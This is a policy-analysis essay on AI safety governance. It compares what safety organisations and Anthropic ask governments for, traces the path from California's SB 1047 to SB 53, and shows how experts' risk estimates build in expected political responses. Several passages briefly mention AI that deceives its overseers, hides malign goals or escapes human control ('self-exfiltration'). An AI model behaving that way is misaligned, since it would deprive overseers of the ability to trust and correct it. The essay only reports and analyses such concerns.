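The media scholar Dave Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks a company should not choose its own rules. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argued that the proposals in the September essay all benefited Anthropic, which already did much of what it wanted the government to require of others. Karpf doubted that embedded evaluators would stay independent. If Anthropic's funders paid them well, they would depend on the company, and if they earned a fifth of what the employees beside them earned, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He also pointed out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public.

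Like Karpf, Sacks suspects self-interest, but he wants fewer rules, whereas Karpf wants the government to write and enforce tougher ones. Axios reported that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) describes one of his objections. The rules would apply to models above 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a measure of computing, while leading models use roughly 10²⁷. A developer using a hundredth of the leaders' computing power would therefore have to pay for compliance, which the leaders can more easily afford. Congress could meet this objection by raising the threshold, and Anthropic's response to such an amendment would be evidence about its motives.

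Some of what Amodei asked for is hard to explain if he was only protecting his company. The legal waiting period would most hurt the company with the most capable model by giving competitors time to catch up, and Karpf himself thinks Anthropic is winning the race. Keeping liability in place and letting states pass stricter laws could also cost the company money. He described the six-week delay as "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

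But a reputation for caution can be worth money too. The essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, noted that they rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's share price is weak evidence of the announcement's long-term cost or of Amodei's motives, but it does mean the announcement was not an obvious financial sacrifice. Commercial interest could also explain a preference for slowing everybody down while Anthropic is ahead. This explanation is hard to refute because it is compatible with almost any of these proposals.

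### Amodei as a single case

SB 53 is better evidence of trimming than the much-quoted sentence from June, because Anthropic had a stronger text and supported a weaker one. This one case shows that trimming happens, but not how common it is among AI experts. Amodei is also an unusual adviser. He can carry out some of his own advice, and his company is now one of the large ones whose opposition can kill a bill, so when he predicts what the industry will accept, he is partly predicting his own decisions.

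The new Congress may show more clearly than any of the essays whether political feasibility shaped Anthropic's proposals. In the December post, Amodei expects several months of intense work on AI legislation and promises to judge state and federal bills by how well they match his five principles. Suppose a committee proposes a 180-day waiting period and has the votes to pass it. If Anthropic supports the proposal without citing new evidence of danger, it probably asked for 60 to 90 days because it thought it could get no more. If it lobbies for a shorter period, a lack of votes cannot be the reason, and it will have to argue that 180 days would do harm. Its position on provisions that burden Anthropic more than its competitors would then help show how far to trust that argument.

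## What safety organisations ask for in policy submissions and bills

Readers can compare what an organisation says is needed with what it asks of a government, as with Amodei's essays and Anthropic's draft bill. They can also compare successive drafts of a bill, because a measure dropped between drafts is one that somebody wanted and then gave up.

Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, argued in *The White House AI Action Plan* (2025) that the AI community should demand consistency between what AI companies say about safety in public and what they lobby for in Washington. The same check can also be applied to his own institute and its allies.

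Its main weakness is that a submission answers the question the government asked.

### The AI Action Plan consultation

That weakness is serious in the largest available set of documents, the responses to the Trump administration's February 2025 invitation to the public to suggest priorities for a national AI Action Plan. According to the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), the plan was meant to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and to spare companies unnecessarily burdensome requirements. But respondents could use their 15 pages to address any relevant AI policy topic, and the suggested topics included risks, regulation and international collaboration, so they were free to ask for a halt.

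NITRD, the federal programme that ran the consultation, published 10,068 responses. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka analysed them in *The People Have Spoken*, both by reading them and with automated text analysis. Such analysis can show how respondents differ from one another, but to tell whether respondents trimmed their recommendations to what they thought was politically feasible, researchers must also compare the responses with each respondent's other publications.

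Seven of the submissions came from organisations that had reason to discuss catastrophic risk. Three came from organisations that want to prevent superintelligence: ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), the Future of Life Institute's *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (2025) and MIRI's *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group with about ten staff, sent *Response to OSTP RFI* (2025), and METR, the evaluators who had promoted responsible scaling policies, sent *Response to Request for Information* (2025). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), another advocacy group, took a more moderate line, as did *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* by Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues (2025) at the Center for a New American Security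 (CNAS), a bipartisan think tank.

| Respondent | Danger described | Strongest measure requested | Remark bearing on feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Superintelligence threatens the survival of the human race | A ban on superintelligent AI, with licences for training large models | Policymakers "might feasibly" keep the regulator inside the Commerce Department |
| Future of Life Institute | Uncontrollable AI could undermine the presidency and national security | A moratorium on AI that could escape human control | Calls the moratorium "targeted" and "prudent" |
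| MIRI | AI poses existential risks to humanity | Coordination with China and limits on the spread of dangerous AI | The advice holds whatever one thinks of extinction risk |
| Center for AI Policy | Loss of control could kill millions | National security audits by third parties | None in its summary |
| METR | AI may plausibly acquire malign goals and hide them | Preparing mandatory reporting, oversight and security rules | No action needs an entirely new regulatory framework |
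| Americans for Responsible Innovation | AI could help terrorists start a pandemic or attack infrastructure | Weapons safeguards as a condition of government contracts | Offers "pragmatic, actionable policies" |
| Chilukuri and colleagues | AI may bring national security risks, including bioweapons | Tighter export controls and security at AI companies | Wants risk management to be "agile" and "pro-innovation" |

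ControlAI came closest to asking for everything it wanted. It told the White House that if companies rushed ahead, "we will all be dead", and asked for a regulator that could prohibit superintelligent AI and order dangerous models to shut down. Developers would need a licence to train any model using more than 10²⁵ operations, and AI systems would not be allowed to improve other AI systems. ControlAI adapted only its presentation to its audience. It argued that narrower AI could deliver the dominance the president wanted, and it described a treaty on AI risk, to be negotiated by an administration of dealmakers, as potentially "the biggest deal in human history". It mentioned what policymakers might feasibly do only once, when discussing which department should house the regulator.

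The Future of Life Institute also made a bold request, but presented its moratorium as a way to protect the presidency. The passage arguing for it warns of "existential challenges to the presidency" and doesn't mention human extinction. Jason Van Beek, who wrote the submission, had advised Senator John Thune, now the majority leader, for 20 years and presumably knew his audience. *Request for Information for a New US AI Action Plan*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, had suggested that responding would be most worthwhile for people who could frame safety to fit the administration's priorities. The moratorium resembles the prohibition on superintelligence that the institute campaigned for seven months later, so there is little sign that it weakened the request itself. But an official who read only the case for the moratorium could easily underestimate how bad the institute thinks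 the outcome might be.

The most surprising case is MIRI, which wrote in 2024 that its objective was to persuade major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and that it believed nothing less would prevent the destruction of humanity. It rejected advice to stay within the Overton window and complained that people at other organisations agreed with it in private but gave a "watered-down version" in public. In its 2025 submission, MIRI did tell the White House that AI poses existential risks. But according to its own summary, it then discussed government capacity, American technological leadership, cooperation with China and restrictions on proliferation, and stressed that these recommendations would be useful regardless of one's view of extinction risk. A halt is very unlikely to be among them, since few people who thought AI was safe would want one.

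Two months later, MIRI researchers published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), they found that three of the four carry an unacceptable chance of catastrophe. In the fourth, humanity would build an "off switch", the ability to monitor and restrict AI development, and would then probably use it for a long halt.

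MIRI announced in 2024 that it would make a "less dramatic request", for the off switch, while working towards a shutdown. The milder advice in the submission may therefore be an early step in an unchanged plan. It still looks like trimming, because MIRI would almost certainly have asked for a halt if the administration had been ready to order one. The trimming did not involve strategic understatement, since MIRI published its real preference both before and after the consultation and mentioned extinction in the submission.

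It is harder to tell whether political feasibility shaped METR's recommendations. In 2023 METR called voluntary commitments insufficient to contain the risks from AI. Its submission describes AI systems that might deceive their overseers, but most of its recommendations begin with "consider". METR ends by reassuring the government that none of its proposals requires restructuring existing authorities, although one is a formal framework that would oblige developers to report large training runs. That reassurance is aimed at an administration that dislikes regulation. But METR also wanted the requirements to depend on the evidence, with reviews before training if tests suggested that the risk was imminent, so it might have given the same advice to a friendlier government.

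The more moderate respondents probably made modest requests because they wanted modest measures. A November report (CNAS, 2025) said that potential loss of control deserved serious attention, but that the uncertainty called for a "nimble approach". Chilukuri and colleagues had asked for much the same in March. CNAS takes no institutional positions, so a strict comparison would use publications by the same authors. Americans for Responsible Innovation said that using government contracts would let the administration act quickly. A contract condition would not bind a company that sold nothing to the government.

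Outsiders have also tried to infer from the AI companies' submissions that the companies trimmed their recommendations. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reports that the word "safety" appears once in OpenAI's submission, once in Google's and never in Meta's. Word counts are a crude measure, because a company can recommend safety tests without calling them that. In *OpenAI #11*, Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had decided to "massively scale back ambition" and had pushed existential risk aside. *More on Various AI Action Plans* describes Anthropic as "strategically biting their tongue" and MIRI as politely declining to do so. These judgements about motive are based only on the text of the submissions.

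All seven organisations answered the same question, and two asked for a ban or a moratorium. The question therefore did not prevent the others from asking for more, though it may have encouraged modest requests. A better comparison would be between one organisation's answers to two governments that asked the same neutral question but differed in their willingness to regulate.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

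A bill reflects what legislators agreed to as well as what experts advised, and the two are easy to confuse. SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in California in 2024, applied to models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. It barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. This was stricter than the annual safety reports that Soares used to sum up the bill.

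In August 2024, before California's SB 1047 reached Governor Newsom, legislators removed a planned state agency for frontier models, dropped perjury penalties for false statements to regulators, and narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Anthropic had asked for similar changes.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He wrote that smaller models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of academics to advise the state on frontier AI. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025.

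| Provision | SB 1047 as passed in 2024 | SB 53 as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Write, follow and publish one, with redactions | Publish and follow one |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Prohibited | No such prohibition |
| Ability to shut a model down fully | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required, but developers must disclose the role of outside evaluators |
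| Serious safety incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |

SB 53 kept SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserved its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Newsom signed it even though it also covered only the largest models, which had been his stated objection to SB 1047. This suggests that the burden on companies mattered more than his veto message implied. An adviser who had taken the message literally would have proposed a bill with a wider scope, and would probably have lost again.

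Supporters of SB 53 give two explanations for its narrower scope. Wiener presented the bill as putting the academics' recommendations into law, and it includes the transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting they had recommended. Amodei points to the compromise that kept another large company neutral. Both explanations can be true of different provisions.

The academics had also favoured checks by third parties. In July 2025, after their report came out, Wiener added annual audits starting in 2030, but legislators had removed them by the time the bill passed in September. A political compromise can explain that deletion, but the academics' advice cannot, since they had asked for outside checks. The missing audits therefore should not be counted as a case of experts trimming their recommendations.

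SB 53's drafts got stronger before they got weaker. The first version, in early 2025, contained little beyond whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster, both left over from SB 1047. Wiener began with the provisions that had attracted the least opposition and asked for more once he had the academics' report to cite. The final text, in September, was weaker than the July version but stronger than the first.

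### Policies without advocates

Some policies never appear in a bill because nobody asks for them. Jason Green-Lowe, who directed the Center for AI Policy, called such policies "orphaned" in a series of posts in 2025. He argued that the AI governance field spent too much effort on research and too little on persuading legislators to pass specific laws. He estimated from job titles on websites and LinkedIn that the United States had the equivalent of 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers and 55.75 advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate.

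He reasoned that governance research does good mainly by making advocates more effective, so its value depends on how many advocates there are. Full-time researchers are useful when there are many advocates, but when there are only a few, the researchers would help more by becoming advocates themselves. He added that most of the research didn't discuss any particular law. He also had a low opinion of consultation responses, which he thought guaranteed only that one official would skim them long enough to catalogue them.

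Green-Lowe had a stake in this argument, because his organisation did the kind of advocacy he recommended and most of the large AI safety funders had declined to support it. He left its ten staff out of the count because he expected them to lose their jobs. Counting all of them as advocates would lower the ratio to about 3.1, which doesn't change his point. The surveyor comparison is weaker than the numbers, because a surveyor's work is useful only on one site, while advocates in 50 states can copy a well-drafted law.

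A reader from CeSIA agreed that many policies were orphaned, but argued that spreading awareness of AI's dangers might achieve more than campaigning for one law, because far more people agree on the risks than on the solutions. The reader also complained that everyone in AI safety was promoting their own idea, and suggested uniting behind "red lines" that even rival states might accept, but conceded that existing red lines were too vague to implement. Green-Lowe answered that he had tried to coordinate American groups but had limited success because they had different funders, principles and interests.

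Advisers can learn very little about a policy's political feasibility if nobody has tried to get it passed. ControlAI's submission is therefore useful even if the White House ignored it, because it gave officials a specific licensing scheme to accept, reject or amend.

Green-Lowe also described organisations that seemed to him to focus on catastrophic risk but took pains to look like ordinary think tanks with broad interests. Others, he said, wanted to avoid attacks from politicians such as Senator Cruz. He thought this was self-defeating, because a politician who mistakes such an organisation for an ordinary think tank has no reason to call it in an AI emergency. It also limits what anyone can learn by comparing documents, since an organisation that hides its main concern in everything it publishes will appear consistent. Readers can detect MIRI's trimming only because MIRI is so open about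 wanting a halt.

His own organisation, the Center for AI Policy, is a milder example. It told the White House that a total loss of control could "disenfranchise, harm, and kill millions of people". In his posts, Green-Lowe wrote that on the current course, developers would release a misaligned superintelligence that was likely to cause billions of deaths. The statements are compatible, since the first describes what could happen quickly and the second what he expected eventually. But an official who read only the first would not have known that the organisation's director feared a much larger catastrophe.

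### Drafting rules before they can pass

An organisation can draft its best policy even if it thinks the policy has no chance of being adopted this year. In *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, Whittlestone recommends preparing blueprints for regulation that is not "politically tractable today" but might become so after an AI incident or a change of government. Whittlestone, who advises the British think tank Centre for Long-Term Resilience, was responding to the loss of interest in safety between the British summit of 2023 and the Paris summit of 2025.

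Whittlestone sees this as one of three tasks for the field. Another is to make better arguments to politicians and the public. The third is to take political interest as fixed and look for policies that reduce AI risk while serving goals the government already has, such as vaccine development or defence against cyberattacks. She insists that the second benefit must be genuine, not a pretext for safety measures. By that standard, the Future of Life Institute's appeal to the presidency is acceptable, if odd, because an AI that escaped human control really would weaken the president. She thinks any single organisation is unlikely to manage all three tasks, and hopes that groups with similar goals will coordinate.

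In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose terms for halting dangerous advances in AI capabilities while keeping today's safe applications available. They wrote the agreement for governments that share the researchers' fears about extinction, whereas MIRI wrote its White House recommendations for readers of any opinion on that risk.

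Preparing for an emergency can take more than having a text ready. METR pointed out that the government might want to intervene directly in a national emergency involving AI, and asked officials to learn how to review companies' safety plans before they urgently needed to. It also wanted early funding for research on how to show that a model is safe, because no one can yet do this reliably and the methods will take years to develop. In 2026 the administration improvised restrictions on frontier models, which supported METR's advice.

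Prepared rules also go out of date. ControlAI proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in March 2025. When Amodei proposed the same threshold 20 months later, Sacks attacked it as a burden on smaller developers. Somebody has to revise the threshold every year or so, even in years when no legislator wants to see it.

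## Risk estimates that already assume a political response

An expert's estimate of how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe depends partly on what she expects governments to do. The size of this effect is easy to calculate.

Let f be the chance of a strong policy response, r the risk of catastrophe with that response, and n the risk without it. Her unconditional risk estimate is

u = f × r + (1 − f) × n

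An expert's overall risk estimate depends partly on how likely they think a strong policy response is. Suppose Anna thinks the risk from AI is 5% with strong policy and 30% without it, and sees a 70% chance that strong policy is adopted. Her overall estimate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 30% = 12.5%. Ben agrees with her about the technology and about what the policy would achieve, but he sees only a 20% chance of adoption, so his estimate is 25%. Most readers would conclude that Ben thinks the technology is twice as dangerous, when he and Anna disagree only about whether the policy will be adopted.

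Experts can also agree on a figure for opposite reasons. Clara thinks AI is much safer than Anna does, and puts the risk at 15% if governments do nothing. But she expects little of governments, so she also arrives at 12.5%.

| Expert | Chance of strong policy | Risk with it | Risk without it | Unconditional estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 70% | 5% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Ben | 20% | 5% | 30% | 25% |
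| Clara | 25% | 5% | 15% | 12.5% |

A legislator deciding whether to support the policy needs to know how much it would reduce the risk, which is n − r. Anna and Ben would both say 25 percentage points, and Clara would say 10, but he can't work this out from their unconditional estimates alone. If he knows only Anna's 12.5% estimate and that the policy would lower the risk to 5%, he may conclude that the policy reduces the risk by only 7.5 points. If he then discounts those 7.5 points because the policy might not pass, he counts that possibility twice, because Anna's estimate already accounts for it.

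Unconditional estimates suit people who cannot influence the outcome, such as an insurer setting a premium. They are less useful to the legislator, because Anna's 12.5% is partly a forecast of how he himself will vote.

### Ord's estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord stated his political assumption openly in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential catastrophes, which would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. He put the chance of one in the next hundred years at about one in six, which Chivers, reviewing the book for The Spectator, described as Russian roulette. Ord's estimate for misaligned AI was about one in ten, a figure that *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* examines.

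Ord explained that these estimates allowed for humanity taking the risks more seriously as they grew. They would have been "substantially higher" had he assumed business as usual, but he thought such figures would mislead readers by overstating the chance of an actual catastrophe. He wrote that humanity was perhaps heading towards Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, but would remove one before pulling the trigger, and might even remove the other if it really tried. With six chambers, removing one bullet cuts the risk from one in three to one in six, so the response Ord expected would halve the total risk. He was describing all the risks together, so the response might reduce the risk from AI by more or less than half.

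Very different beliefs could lead to the same estimate of one in six. One person might be certain that humanity will respond and that the response will halve the risk, while another might give humanity a 50% chance of responding but expect a response to remove the risk completely. Ord's image is closer to the first belief. Under the second, whether any risk remained would depend on whether governments acted.

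If a published estimate falls over the years, readers also need to know why. In a later essay, Ord separates risks that people have lowered from risks that turn out to have been lower all along. His example is climate change, where action has cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been, and new evidence suggests that temperature is less sensitive to emissions than people had feared. An AI estimate can also fall because the expert has become more hopeful about laws nobody has passed yet.

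*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that uncertainty of an order of magnitude or more may remain appropriate for existential risks, however long people study them. A factor of two from politics looks minor by comparison. But an expert can remove the political part of the uncertainty by stating which political response she assumes, which is much easier than settling how dangerous the technology is.

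### What surveys tell respondents to assume

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the best-known figures, which come from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The median answer was 5% for the probability of "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity, and also 5% when the question specified the next 100 years. The median was 10% when the question asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by human inability to control advanced AI.

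None of the three questions includes a policy assumption, so the answers are presumably unconditional. But only about 10% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Many may have made no political forecast and pictured events continuing much as they were in 2023.

Other parts of the survey included assumptions, which readers could easily and mistakenly apply to the extinction questions. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every task, they told respondents to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption". It is unclear whether a government halt would count as a disruption. Another question asked respondents to assume that such machines would exist at some point and then judge the long-run effects. The median probability they gave for an extremely bad outcome was 5%.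 That assumption rules out a successful permanent ban, but respondents still had to guess about any milder policy.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part in the survey and later regretted it, complained to Scientific American that the scenarios did not make clear what the hypothetical AI could do or when. The survey also did not specify what policy response to assume. Grace replied in the same article, *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that it was important to know whether most AI researchers considered existential risk a concern. The survey can show that without specifying a policy, but not how much of the danger researchers think a policy would remove.

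#### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026 specified the speed of AI progress instead of the policy. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the probability experts gave to an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The median was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks.

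Progress can be slow for many reasons, so these two figures are not the risks with and without a pause. A treaty that slowed progress would probably also create inspectors and rules for dangerous models, while a shortage of chips would not. Both figures also assume some policy response, because some forecasters expected warning events to lead governments to impose protective rules before a catastrophe became that large.

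The same experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The institute had forecasts of this policy response and of the risk, but had not asked how the response would change the risk. The answer might have been that restricting one release would do little about the danger in 2100.

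#### Surveys with a policy scenario

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the arithmetic above. It reports a three-round Delphi study from late 2025 in which 272 experts assessed 24 risks over the next five years under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no measures aimed specifically at AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address those risks. MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the question wording, says the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

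For AI with dangerous capabilities, the average estimated probability of catastrophic harm was 21.5% under business as usual and 12% with pragmatic mitigations. For misaligned AI, it fell from 17% to 9%. These numbers are higher than the extinction figures partly because "catastrophic" included harms such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

With these averages, the estimate for dangerous capabilities could range only from 12% to 21.5%, depending on how likely someone thinks pragmatic mitigations are. Someone who gave the mitigations a 70% chance would estimate about 15%, and someone who gave them a 20% chance would estimate about 20%. Political beliefs therefore affect the estimate less than in the example of Anna and Ben, perhaps because five years is little time for new measures to work, or because pragmatic measures are mild.

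But deciding what counts as "pragmatic" involves a judgement about political feasibility. An expert who thinks governments will accept only reporting rules may imagine a weak package and expect little improvement, while one who thinks licensing is realistic may imagine a much stronger one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have had different policies in mind. They kept the description short because they feared that something more specific, such as a percentage of GDP, would influence the answers without meaning much to respondents. That worry is reasonable for spending figures, but naming a law would avoid it.

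An earlier survey came close to asking specialists for two risk estimates, one unconditional and one assuming no response. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021) reports on a survey sent in August 2020 to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, of whom 75 replied. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, the median estimate of the chance of an AI-related catastrophe was about 10%, rising to about 25% without a directed effort to prevent one.

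Two such figures imply a minimum probability that the person giving them must assign to a directed effort. Since r cannot be below zero, f must be at least 1 − u/n. Someone who gave both medians as her own estimates would have to think a directed effort at least 60% likely, even if she expected it to remove all the risk. This calculation is only an illustration, because a group's medians need not describe any one member. A "directed effort" could also consist mostly of technical research, with little new law.

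*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports a survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, 44 of whom replied. It asked how likely the future was to go badly because humanity had not done enough technical safety research. The intended comparison was with a similar world that put a huge effort into such research. The question is close to asking about the respondent's preferred response, but that response is research, and politics matters only as a way to fund it.

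| Survey | What respondents had to assume about policy | Median or average risk |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, extinction questions | Nothing | 5% or 10% |
| *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, by 2100 | Nothing, but progress is slow or rapid | 2% or 10% |
| Saeri and colleagues, dangerous capabilities by 2030 | No added measures, or pragmatic ones | 21.5% or 12% |
| Clarke and colleagues, as reported by Astral Codex Ten | Nothing, or no directed effort | 10% or 25% |

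The rows define harm differently, so comparing one row with another says little about whether experts have become more or less worried.

### How an estimate can undermine itself

Suppose a minister will back strong AI laws only if the risk is above 15%. She reads Anna's estimate of 12.5%, decides the danger is tolerable and does nothing. But Anna's estimate was low because she expected political action, and without it she would put the risk at 30%.

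A published figure can also be too high for the same reason. If governments responded in proportion to the published risk, the chance of strong policy might be four times that figure, up to a maximum of 100%. Anna's and Ben's views of the technology would then give the following results.

| Published estimate | Resulting chance of strong policy | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 50% | 17.5% |
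| 15% | 60% | 15% |
| 25% | 100% | 5% |

Only the 15% estimate remains correct after publication. Publishing Ben's 25% estimate would prompt governments to act, which would cut the risk to 5%, and critics might then accuse him of exaggerating. If the experts instead published both conditional estimates, 5% with strong policy and 30% without it, these would stay correct whatever governments did.

No government reacts to a single number this mechanically, and it would be hard to show that a low AI estimate had ever caused inaction, because officials seldom say which figure reassured them. Still, the problem is a good reason for experts to separate the two estimates when they advise people who can change the policy. Ord was right that a business-as-usual figure alone can overstate the chance of catastrophe, but a minister deciding whether to end business as usual needs it as much as almost any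 other figure. Karnofsky's 2023 estimate of more than 10% was roughly a business-as-usual figure.

### Three questions for a survey

A survey could separate experts' views of the technology from their political forecasts by asking each respondent for the probability of the same catastrophe, by the same date, in three situations:

- Governments adopt no AI laws beyond those already in force, and companies keep only their present safety rules.
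- Governments and companies do whatever the respondent expects them to do.
- Governments adopt and keep the policy the respondent thinks best.

If Anna answered 30%, 12.5% and 5%, researchers could calculate that she expects 70% of the risk reduction she thinks her preferred policy would bring (17.5 of 25 points). For Ben the figure would be 20%. Respondents would also have to describe their preferred policies, because one might have a worldwide halt in mind and another a testing law. To compare experts, researchers would need to ask everyone about at least one specific policy.

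Survey designers could then ask which policy the respondent would recommend to a government today, and how large the risk would be under that policy. Suppose an expert answered 25% for the reporting rules she recommends and 5% for the halt she prefers. Her answers would show how much more risk she expects under the rules than under the halt, but not why she recommends the rules instead.

As in the randomised test of experts' advice, the question should say that governments acted for reasons unrelated to new evidence about AI. Otherwise, an expert may give a high estimate of the risk under a halt because she imagines that an alarming incident prompted it. The question should also define the policy exactly. Days after the Forecasting Research Institute's survey closed, the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models, but the restriction did not meet the institute's definition because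 the models had already been released.

Small differences in wording can affect estimates even when they have nothing to do with politics. In the 2023 survey, the group asked about extinction from loss of control gave a higher median estimate than the group asked about extinction from AI advances in general, even though the general question includes loss of control. Grace and colleagues also cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. The three questions should therefore use identical wording apart from the policy. Asking some respondents only one of them would show whether people adjust their answers because they have seen the other two.

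No published survey appears to have asked AI experts to estimate risk in all three cases: business as usual, the policy response they expect, and the one they prefer. Saeri and colleagues asked about business as usual and a loosely defined improvement, but not about the other two cases. Grace and colleagues came close to asking about preferences when they had respondents choose the speed of AI progress that would make them most optimistic, assuming that any change affected all projects equally. About 35% chose slower progress and 38% chose faster, but they were not asked how large the risk would be at that speed.

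According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace has led this survey four times, most recently in 2024. She and her colleagues already assign different versions of questions at random, so they could add a version of the extinction question that assumes no new policy and compare the responses with those to the current wording.

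## Whether experts state a lower risk than they believe

A legislator who hears an expert give a low estimate of the risk from AI cannot tell from the number alone why she gave it. She may sincerely believe it because she expects governments to act. She may believe the risk is higher but state a lower figure so that politicians keep listening (strategic understatement). Or she may have come to believe the lower figure because she feels that nothing can be done about the danger.

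In 2025 an OpenAI employee called dangerous superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity, but thought the odds of it killing or disempowering people in the next few decades were tiny. When someone expressed surprise, the employee explained that such systems would probably take longer than that to arrive, and that the odds already allowed for humanity's response. The estimate was unconditional, so it included the employee's expectation of slow progress and a competent response. Nothing in the explanation suggests that the employee believed the risk was higher, though readers could easily have taken the estimate for understatement.

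### What researchers admit to holding back

Geoffrey Hinton has said that his own estimate of existential risk from AI is higher than the one he gives in public. In a 2024 recording, he said he thought the risk was above 50%, but didn't say so because other people thought it was lower. Allowing for everyone's opinions, he gave 10% to 20%. In a later interview, which TechSpot reported, he repeated the lower range and called it "just a wild guess".

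His stated reason was respect for his colleagues' judgement, not fear that nobody would listen, so this was not strategic understatement as defined here. Moving towards informed people who disagree is often sensible. But it can mean giving one's own opinion very little weight. Suppose Hinton's own figure is 50%, his colleagues' is 5% (a median from the 2023 survey of AI researchers), and he reports 15%. The weight w on his own view is then given by

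0.50w + 0.05(1 − w) = 0.15

which makes w about 0.22. If every expert adjusted this much before speaking, two people who privately differed by 45 percentage points would publish figures only 10 points apart. A legislator would see far more agreement than there was. Experts could avoid this by giving both numbers, as Hinton did on that occasion.

Other researchers describe leaving things out rather than giving a lower number. In 2025, employees of several AI companies argued online about whether those who would prefer a ban on artificial general intelligence (AGI) should say so in public. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind explained that in interviews he says only true things, takes care with the more alarming parts, and avoids subjects on which he can't say anything worthwhile. He acknowledged that people who heard him on a recent podcast and thought he was sharing all his views might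 draw wrong conclusions. He regretted that but thought his approach was still worthwhile, and said audiences should assume that anyone who represents a large company is holding something back.

Soares disagreed with him. He thought most people who listen to alignment podcasts hear a lot of cheerful optimism and none of the horror that a risk above 5% ought to cause, and conclude that the scientists have things under control. Soares is probably right about the listeners, since few of them know how companies manage interviews. But the DeepMind researcher's silence about a ban partly reflects what he believes. He doubted that a ban was politically achievable or that governments would carry it out well, and he didn't think alignment was so hard that every other plan was doomed.

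Soares has given examples of statements he objects to. In one, a speaker who thinks superintelligence is the pressing danger tells officials only that everyone can agree terrorists shouldn't get help with bioweapons. In another, a speaker who thinks the danger is substantial says that AI companies put civilisation at risk in unlikely, extreme cases. Only the second is strategic understatement, because the speaker states a lower probability than they believe. Soares didn't attribute either statement to a named person.

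The best example in MIRI's essay on courage of people holding back for political reasons is a Washington dinner. The writer later added that the other guests had told him how surprised they were by the official's fears, and that they were blunter at later meetings he attended. This suggests that they had bigger worries than the one they raised about Iran. But this is a second-hand account of one evening, and nobody at the table gave a probability.

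### Political caution and employers' rules

The DeepMind researcher mostly described limits set by employers. He said that company communications staff often require the right to edit a podcast, and that employees who cause trouble stop getting permission to do interviews. He thought a company might fire someone who repeatedly defied instructions, but he was more worried that senior managers would come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them. He also said that jargon helps. The term "self-exfiltration" is harder to turn into a hostile headline than talk of an AI escaping from a data centre, though specialists understand both to mean the same thing.

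Employers can also influence what evidence researchers produce. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee recalls policy, communications and legal staff checking papers and blog posts for unflattering implications. He said most comments from outside the research team were about appearances rather than quality. The reviews affected which projects people were willing to start, he said, since nobody wants to spend months on a paper that the company won't release. Another former OpenAI researcher said that claims about AI's benefits faced a "much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

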